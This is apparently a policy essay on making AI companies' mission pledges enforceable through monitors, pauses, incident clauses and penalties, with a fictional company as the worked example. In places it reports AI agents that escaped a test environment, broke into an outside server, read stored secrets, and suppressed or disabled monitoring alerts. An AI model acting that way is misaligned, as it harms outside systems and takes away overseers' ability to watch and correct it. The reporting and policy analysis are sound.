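Microsoft's committee succeeded, but the documentation took years instead of the planned nine months. Microsoft's engineers had never properly written down how their systems worked, and some of those who knew had left. By 2006 the committee and its staff numbered 40, and by late 2008 Microsoft's own documentation team had grown from 10 people to 800. The committee sometimes wrote the documents itself, and Microsoft adopted some of them unchanged. That probably sped things up, but a monitor that does the company's work then has to judge work it did itself.

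The judge extended the judgment in 2008 because of these delays, without finding that Microsoft had wilfully broken it. The five-year judgment was in its seventh year when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued its *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009), and it did not end until May 2011. Arnao and colleagues think the committee was indispensable. Their contributors include employees of the search engine DuckDuckGo and the advertising firm adMarketplace, which both stand to gain from strict oversight of Google. The record they describe shows that the committee got usable documents out of Microsoft, but it provides much less evidence about whether competition recovered.

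### A slow start at Google

The Google committee shows how long a monitor can take to start work. Mehta appointed the first three members on 21 January 2026, but they did not start properly until 30 March because the two sides were still negotiating the members' contracts. The government wanted full-time members on the salaries of senior Silicon Valley executives, while Google wanted part-time members paid like expert witnesses, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Seeks Clarity on Roles and Pay for Oversight Panel* (2026). Google also proposed one-year terms instead of three-year ones, so members would have had to renegotiate their pay every year with the company they were monitoring.

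The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) describes other delays. On 2 April the plaintiffs passed on the committee's request for Google's advice on data security and for an interview with an employee who knew the subject. A month later, Google had provided neither. Google sent its first draft of the agreement on access to source code on 14 April, and nobody had signed it by early May. The plaintiffs expected competitors to start receiving Google's data in late autumn at the earliest, about a year after the judgment.

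This is the plaintiffs' account, and Mehta had allowed a year to set up the committee. But the judgment's simple bans, such as one on certain exclusive contracts, took effect on 3 February without the committee's help. An AI company might release several models in a year, so a drafter should name the monitor and attach the signed contracts before the duties begin, or forbid new releases until the monitor has started work.

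Independent monitors are also hard to find in a small industry. Courthouse News reports that the committee's chair, Tammy Savage, is a former Microsoft executive, and that another member worked at Microsoft until 2015. Microsoft competes with Google in search, so Google will probably bring up those jobs if it loses an important dispute. The jobs don't prove bias, and a committee with no industry experience would be easier to fool.

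The rule on future jobs causes a different problem. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), filed in August, both sides proposed barring members and staff from joining certain companies for a year after leaving, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. The list covers many of the best employers for an AI engineer. A monitor of an AI company would need a similar rule, since an engineer who hopes to work for the company may go easy on it. The monitor would probably also have to pay people for the year they sit out.

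Google has won some arguments about the committee. In June Mehta said the company deserved more information about it, though he expected to settle future disputes very quickly, according to May (2026), in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. The arrangement may also change on appeal. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

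### What a monitor costs

Apple's dispute with its monitor shows how much one can cost. In 2013 a judge found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books, and appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to monitor its antitrust training and policies for two years. He charged $1,100 an hour, and his first bill, for two weeks, was $138,432. Apple objected to the bill and tried to have him removed. The courts kept him but confirmed that he could only assess Apple's compliance programme, not look for new violations. When his term ended in 2015, the Justice Department said that Apple had improved its policies but had never really cooperated with him.

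At $1,100 an hour, one person working 2,000 hours a year would cost $2.2 million, which is a lot for a charity but almost nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, a monitor who charges by the hour has a reason to keep finding problems. In 2021 the Justice Department decided to cap monitors' fees in its new police consent decrees and to hold a hearing after five years on whether to end each decree. A yearly budget would also work for an AI company's monitor, as long as the monitor can ask for more money after a serious incident.

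A company can pay for a monitor and still ignore it. French regulators fined Google €250 million in 2024, partly because it had failed to cooperate with the monitor overseeing its promises to news publishers. The New York jails ignored hundreds of their monitor's recommendations. A contract should require the company to accept or reject each recommendation in writing within a fixed time, so that failing to respond is itself a breach.

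### Naming someone to decide what a term means

When the parties can't agree on a test to replace a vague term, they can still agree on who will decide whether the term applies.

Under OpenAI's earlier deal with Microsoft, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had built AGI, and Microsoft would then lose its rights to later technology. On 28 October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

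A judge asked to stop the payments would only have to check what the panel had decided, as with a halt ordered by OpenAI's safety committee. Courts generally accept an expert's answer if the expert was honest and answered the question in the contract. Delaware's courts tend to let experts decide only factual questions, so a drafter who wants the panel to interpret the contract as well should say so.

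But the companies' announcement did not say who would choose the experts, what definition or evidence they would use, or how long they would have. The experts could disagree about AGI, and if they split with no voting rule, the dispute would go back to court. The panel also had no role until OpenAI declared AGI, so if OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, no outsider could have asked the panel to check.

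The panel now appears to have lost most of its purpose. In April 2026 the two companies announced that OpenAI's payments would run until 2030 whatever its technology achieved, up to a total cap, and that Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. The full contract isn't public, so it may still provide for the panel. But the companies, which have excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, seem to have preferred fixed dates to a definition of AGI.

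A drafter who can't find a suitable date or number should name the panel's members and their replacements, limit them to a yes-or-no question, and give them a deadline. The contract should also say who besides the company can put the question to them, and what happens if they don't answer.

### Consequences that don't need a new trial

Musk waited 21 months for a verdict in his case against OpenAI. If a company faces no consequence until a case like that ends, it can release a model, earn money from it and argue about the breach afterwards. The consequence should therefore follow from something anyone can see, such as a missing report or a written finding by the monitor.

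The company still needs a way to challenge a mistake, and British construction law has a good one. Either side can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. The loser has to comply straight away but can reopen the question in court later.

A duty to pause works well under this model, because delay then harms the company instead of the public. The Google judgment includes a limited duty of this kind. If Google wants to act against a competitor that it accuses of misusing its advertising service, and the plaintiffs object in court, Google must wait at least two weeks to give the judge time to step in. An AI contract could require a similar wait before a release if the monitor objects. The duty should also cover internal use, but exempt urgent security fixes.

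Banks have operated under much longer restrictions. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its management. The restriction lasted until June 2025. It gave the bank a strong reason to improve, and the Federal Reserve never had to put a price on the harm. But vague conditions for lifting a pause could keep an AI company out of the market long after it has fixed the fault.

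A breach can also trigger an automatic loss of control rights. Under New York Stock Exchange rules, holders of preferred shares should be able to elect at least two directors if the company misses the equivalent of six quarterly dividends. They don't have to prove that anyone behaved badly. An AI company's certificate could similarly let an outside body appoint two directors if the company missed two safety reports. That right would last until the company published both reports.

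Public notice is the easiest consequence to impose. The company, or the monitor if the company refuses, announces the breach within a few days. Customers, employees and investors can then react, and an attorney general who didn't know about the breach can investigate. The Microsoft and Google judgments both forbid committee members to make public statements, which protects trade secrets but removes this pressure on the company. A short notice naming the duty and the date of the breach would reveal very little. Notice alone probably won't stop a company that expects to make billions from a release.

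### The limits on punishment

A fixed payment seems to be the simplest consequence, and some companies have already agreed to one. The Italian energy company Enel sold bonds that would pay an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest if it missed a climate target. In 2023 it emitted 160 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, above the target of 148, and the higher rate applied without a lawsuit. The increase cost Enel €2.5 million a year on each €1 billion of bonds.

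American courts won't enforce a payment for breach of contract if its only purpose is to punish. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts allows the parties to fix damages in advance at an amount that is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and how hard the loss would be to prove. California courts usually uphold the amount unless the party challenging it shows that it was unreasonable when the contract was made. English courts are more willing to enforce these payments, and ask whether the payment is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in performance.

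The harm from breaking an AI mission is extremely hard to prove, which helps a drafter justify a payment fixed in advance, but the amount still needs a basis. If a company fails to deliver a test report and the state would have to spend $3 million on replacement tests, a $3 million payment looks like compensation. A $500 million payment looks like a punishment, especially if the same sum is due for a report that is one day late. The amounts a court will enforce may therefore be too small to worry a company valued at $852 billion, and a pause or a loss of board seats will usually matter more. Courts dislike forfeitures, so these remedies also need careful drafting, and they are easier to defend if they end when the company complies.

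A legislature can set larger penalties because the contract rule doesn't apply to statutes. But the government may then need the trial that the drafter wanted to avoid. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury trial before the SEC can collect a civil penalty. A consent decree is a useful middle course. In decrees that settle federal pollution cases, companies commonly agree to pay a listed sum for each day they miss a deadline, as soon as the government demands it in writing.

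Contempt is the strongest consequence, but it requires a court order, and some contempt fines also require a jury trial. During a coal strike in 1989, a Virginia judge announced a fine for each future breach of his detailed order against the miners' union, and then imposed more than $64 million in fines. In *International Union, United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the $52 million still in dispute because the fines punished past violations of a complicated set of rules, which entitled the union to a criminal trial with a jury. A judge can impose a fine without a jury if the defendant can stop it by obeying. An order against an AI company should therefore make the fine grow each day until the company hands over the report or withdraws the model.

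## A worked example: redrafting a beneficial-AI clause

Larkfield AI is an imaginary Delaware public benefit corporation. No charity controls it, and its shares are not listed. Its certificate says only that it will "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", the mission stated in OpenAI's *Our structure*.

Larkfield's lawyers follow the drafting procedure, keep that sentence, and write six duties beneath it. The duties go into a contract with the Wexcombe Foundation, a nonprofit that Larkfield does not control. Pellam Testing is the evaluator. Every name and figure in the draft is illustrative.

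*Purpose.* Larkfield exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If a clause below is unclear, the reading that better serves this purpose applies.

1. *Evaluation.* Larkfield shall give Pellam each new model at least 30 days before releasing it. Pellam shall run the ten hacking tasks in Schedule A and send a signed report to Larkfield and Wexcombe. Larkfield shall not release the model until ten days after Wexcombe receives the report.
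2. *Pause.* If the model completes three or more of the ten tasks, Larkfield shall not release it until Pellam reports a repeat test in which it completes fewer than three.
3. *Incidents.* Larkfield shall report to Wexcombe within 72 hours of discovering that one of its models has entered a computer system without permission.
4. *Fixed share.* Within 45 days of the end of each quarter, Larkfield shall pay 2 percent of that quarter's revenue to an independent fund for AI safety research.
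5. *Notice.* Larkfield shall give Wexcombe 60 days' written notice, with reasons, before its directors vote to change the purpose.
6. *Enforcement.* Wexcombe may ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to order Larkfield to perform any of these clauses. Larkfield shall pay Wexcombe's reasonable legal costs.

A real Schedule A would cover more dangers than hacking, and somebody would have to justify the threshold of three.

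Wexcombe can sue because it is a party to the contract. It should also own a share in Larkfield. Delaware law normally leaves business decisions to a company's directors, but since 2024 a statute has expressly let a company promise a stockholder that it will not take certain actions. The share need not carry economic rights, and without them Wexcombe would not profit from a rushed release. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Class T stock that its trust uses to elect directors has no such rights.

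### A late incident report

Suppose that on 3 March a Larkfield model breaks out of a test and into a hospital supplier's server. The next day an engineer tells a colleague in a chat message that the model "may have got out", but testing continues. The supplier announces the break-in on 12 March. Larkfield's security team confirms the cause on 17 March, and the company tells Wexcombe on 19 March.

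| | Old sentence | New clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue? | Stockholders with at least 2 percent of the shares | Wexcombe |
| What must the judge decide? | Whether the mission covers a model that may not be AGI; whether the directors balanced safety against profit | Whether the model entered the server without permission; when Larkfield discovered it; when Wexcombe got the report |
| What is the evidence? | Board minutes, and experts who disagree about the risk | Server logs, the chat message and the date on the report |
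| What could the judge order? | Probably nothing; at best, a declaration that the directors failed to balance | A declaration that the report was late |

Under the new wording, Wexcombe only has to show that the model got into the server, so the judge avoids some difficult questions. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires some reports only if a model deceived its developer and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that nobody may be able to tell whether this has happened without the information the report is supposed to provide.

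But the word "discovering" leaves room for dispute about when the deadline starts. Larkfield will say it discovered the break-in on 17 March, when its security team was sure, and so reported in time, while Wexcombe will say Larkfield discovered it on 4 March. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also counts its reporting deadline from "discovering" an incident.

In OpenAI's July incident, a lawyer could defend several dates as the moment of discovery. According to Not For Private Gain, staff noticed in May that agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand why it mattered. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The break-in at Hugging Face followed on the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were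 responsible, according to Tom's Hardware.

The remedy is also weak. By the time Wexcombe gets to court, it has the report, so there is little left for the court to order. The clause doesn't specify what a report must contain, so Larkfield could send a two-sentence report.

### A release against the evaluator's finding

In the second case, Pellam reports that a new model completed four of the ten tasks. Larkfield's chief executive thinks two of the tasks were unfair and knows that a competitor is about to launch. Three days after the report, Larkfield gives 5,000 customers access to the model and calls this a "preview".

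| | Old sentence | New clauses |
|---|---|---|
| What must the judge decide? | Whether humanity is better off with the model now or later; whether the directors were informed and free of conflicts | Whether Pellam reported three or more completed tasks; whether a repeat test came out lower; whether a preview is a release |
| What is the evidence? | Forecasts of the model's benefits and dangers; board minutes | Pellam's report and the customers' accounts |
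| What could the judge order? | Almost certainly nothing, if the directors took advice and had no conflict | Switch off all customer access by a stated hour, until Pellam reports a score below three |

The judge does not have to decide whether Pellam's tasks were fair, because Larkfield agreed to be bound by the score. If Larkfield thinks the test was bad, its remedy is to have another one run.

The purpose helps a judge interpret "release," which could mean a public launch or any use by outsiders. The danger from a model that can break into networks does not depend on what the company calls the launch, so a judge told to prefer the reading that serves humanity would probably treat the preview as a release. The order should avoid the word and forbid the company from giving any customer access to the model.

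The judge can order an online service to be shut down, but an order to withdraw a model that people have already downloaded would achieve very little. The ten-day wait is meant to get Wexcombe into court before anyone downloads the model, but it only helps if Larkfield observes the wait or announces its plans.

A power to delay can sometimes work without a court. Not For Private Gain reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback. That is encouraging, but it is the committee's own account and does not show what OpenAI would do if a delay were very expensive.

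The closest real allegation came in September 2026, when the Midas Project said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Under Larkfield's first clause, a missing report would block the release.

### What a month is worth

We can judge whether SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would deter a large developer by comparing it with what the developer might earn from releasing a model a month early.

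Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was $17 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). For illustration, the calculation below assumes that the new model would raise revenue by 10 percent for the extra month and that the extra sales would earn the company's overall margin.

| Step | Amount |
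|---|---|
| Average monthly revenue ($17 billion ÷ 3) | $5.67 billion |
| Extra revenue from the early month (10 percent) | $567 million |
| Extra profit (15 percent of that) | $85 million |
| Maximum penalty for one violation | $1 million |

The early release would earn 85 times the penalty. Even if the model raised revenue by 0.12 percent, the profit would cover the penalty. OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. On the same assumptions, OpenAI would gain $50 million.

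The company might also get away with it. If G is the gain from a breach and p is the chance of having to pay, a fine F deters a company that cares only about money when

p × F > G

With a gain of $85 million and a 50% chance of having to pay the fine (also illustrative), the fine would have to exceed $170 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. Counting each day of the early month as a separate violation would bring the total fine to only about $30 million.

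A fixed fine deters smaller companies more effectively. SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers, but one with yearly revenue just above the $500 million threshold would gain about $625,000 on the same assumptions, which is less than a $1 million penalty it was certain to pay.

The cost of a pause rises with the size of the company. If Larkfield had Anthropic's revenue, a one-month pause would cancel the $85 million it hoped to gain from releasing early. Nobody would have to calculate that sum or prove it in court. The company would also want to fix the fault quickly, because each further month would cost it about as much again.

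Larkfield could still ignore the pause, which is only a promise until a judge orders the company to stop. If Larkfield disobeyed that order, it would be in contempt, and its daily fine would need to exceed about $2.8 million to cancel the profit from staying on the market. Unlike the $1 million penalty, that fine can keep rising until Larkfield obeys.

If a faulty test by Pellam leads to a mistaken pause, Larkfield loses $85 million a month and the public waits for a useful product. The draft doesn't give Larkfield the right to a repeat test within a week or so, and Larkfield should insist on one.

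### How to obey the draft and defeat it

A hostile lawyer could get around every one of these clauses.

| Clause | A way to comply that defeats the aim |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Give Pellam an early version, then train the model further and release the stronger one |
| Pause | Keep asking for repeat tests until the model gets a low score by luck |
| Incidents | Tell staff to investigate slowly and not to speculate in writing |
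| Fixed share | Pay the fund, and cut Larkfield's own safety budget by the same amount |
| Notice | Leave the purpose alone and stop following it |
| Enforcement | Stay on such good terms with Wexcombe that it never sues |

Repeat tests could give Larkfield a low score without any change to the model. Suppose the model has a 40 percent chance of completing each task, independently of the others. It would score below three in about 17 percent of tests. If Larkfield could ask for five repeats, the chance of at least one low score would be about 60 percent. Using the average of all the tests would remove most of this advantage.

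A bigger gap in the evaluation clause is that Larkfield can avoid it by never releasing the model. Arnold and Llerena expect the models developers use internally to be more capable than their public ones, and sometimes to have fewer safeguards. Not For Private Gain describes a similar gap at OpenAI. The company's Preparedness Framework covers models it uses internally, but the narrower document it wrote in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 mostly covers models it deploys externally.

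The 2 percent payment is easy to check against audited accounts, but no judge could tell whether Larkfield would have spent the money on safety anyway. Not For Private Gain raises a related concern about the OpenAI Foundation, which joined a programme to help American workers adapt to AI. Several other technology companies apparently paid for their part in the programme with business funds, so the Foundation may have saved OpenAI Group an expense.

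Clause 5 protects only the wording of the purpose. Larkfield could start describing its mission as building AGI, as Not For Private Gain says OpenAI sometimes does, and run the company accordingly. It would owe no notice because no vote would take place. The clause also gives Wexcombe no veto over a proposed change.

The last clause depends on Wexcombe being willing to sue. Its staff may hope for jobs at Larkfield, or may prefer quiet influence to a lawsuit. It would help to give a second body the right to sue if Wexcombe does nothing for 30 days, provided somebody tells that body about the breach.

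### Two repairs

The evaluation and incident clauses most urgently need repair, because the other duties depend on outsiders knowing what Larkfield's models can do and have done. The new figures are also illustrative.

*Evaluation, repaired.* Larkfield shall not let customers or its own staff use a new model outside its test environment until ten days after Wexcombe receives Pellam's report. The report shall record a digital fingerprint of the model and safeguards that Pellam tested. Larkfield shall use only a version with the same fingerprint.

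A digital fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. In practice, any change to the file changes the code. A judge could compare two codes to tell whether Larkfield had swapped the model. Even a harmless correction would change the code, so Pellam would need the power to approve minor updates within, say, two days.

This clause would not have stopped the July break-in, because OpenAI's models escaped from the test environment itself. To prevent a similar break-in, Larkfield would also need the duty to have outsiders test the environment first.

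*Incidents (redrafted).* Larkfield shall notify Wexcombe within 72 hours if one of its models enters, or tries to enter, any computer system, including Larkfield's own, without permission. The 72 hours start when a member of staff first records a suspicion of this in writing, or five days after a log first records it, whichever is earlier. Larkfield shall answer the questions in Schedule B within 14 days of the notice. It shall not run the model again until it has answered them.

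In the March example, the engineer's chat message would start the notice period on 4 March, and the notice would be due on 7 March, 12 days before Larkfield reported. The new wording also covers attempts and break-ins at the company itself, which may be the earliest warning. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on its own systems, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

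Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and a fuller report later when a quick report would interfere with containing the incident. Their list of unanswered questions about the July break-in would make a good Schedule B. They wanted to know how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether similar incidents had given it warning. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators OpenAI let in had agreed not to examine whether the company acted properly on what it knew. A fixed schedule would stop Larkfield from narrowing the questions after an incident, and a judge could order it to provide any missing answers.

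The ban on running the model takes effect without a hearing. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, three days after its agents crashed an internal server. Larkfield could not resume tests after a crash like that until it had explained what happened, though it could restart even if the explanation was poor.

Staff might respond by putting less in writing, so the log entries matter. But logs can fail too. Boone reports that OpenAI discovered this autumn that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Larkfield should keep its logs on a system the models cannot reach, and the contract should treat a gap in the logs as an incident.

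### What the clauses leave out

Larkfield could obey all six clauses, repaired or not, and still do nothing to share benefits fairly. It could sell its best model only to the richest companies, put millions of people out of work and keep 98 percent of its revenue.

The fixed share could go to the public instead of to safety research, but someone would have to decide who gets it. If Larkfield had Anthropic's revenue, 2 percent of a quarter would be $340 million. Split equally, that would give everyone on earth about 4 cents. It could instead give $50,000 each to 6,800 people who had lost their jobs to AI, or all go to clinics in the poorest countries. A court could enforce any of these if the contract named it, but could not choose among them based only on the words "benefits all of humanity", because people who accept those words disagree about what is fair.

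Larkfield could add narrower promises that a judge could check, such as free access for public hospitals in named countries. Each would be worth having, but no list of them would amount to a fair share for everybody, and the company doesn't control most of what decides whether people gain from AI, such as taxes and schools.

The old sentence is also about artificial general intelligence (AGI) built by anyone, while the six clauses cover only Larkfield's models. If a competitor builds AGI first, Larkfield could keep every promise in the contract without doing anything to make that system benefit anyone.
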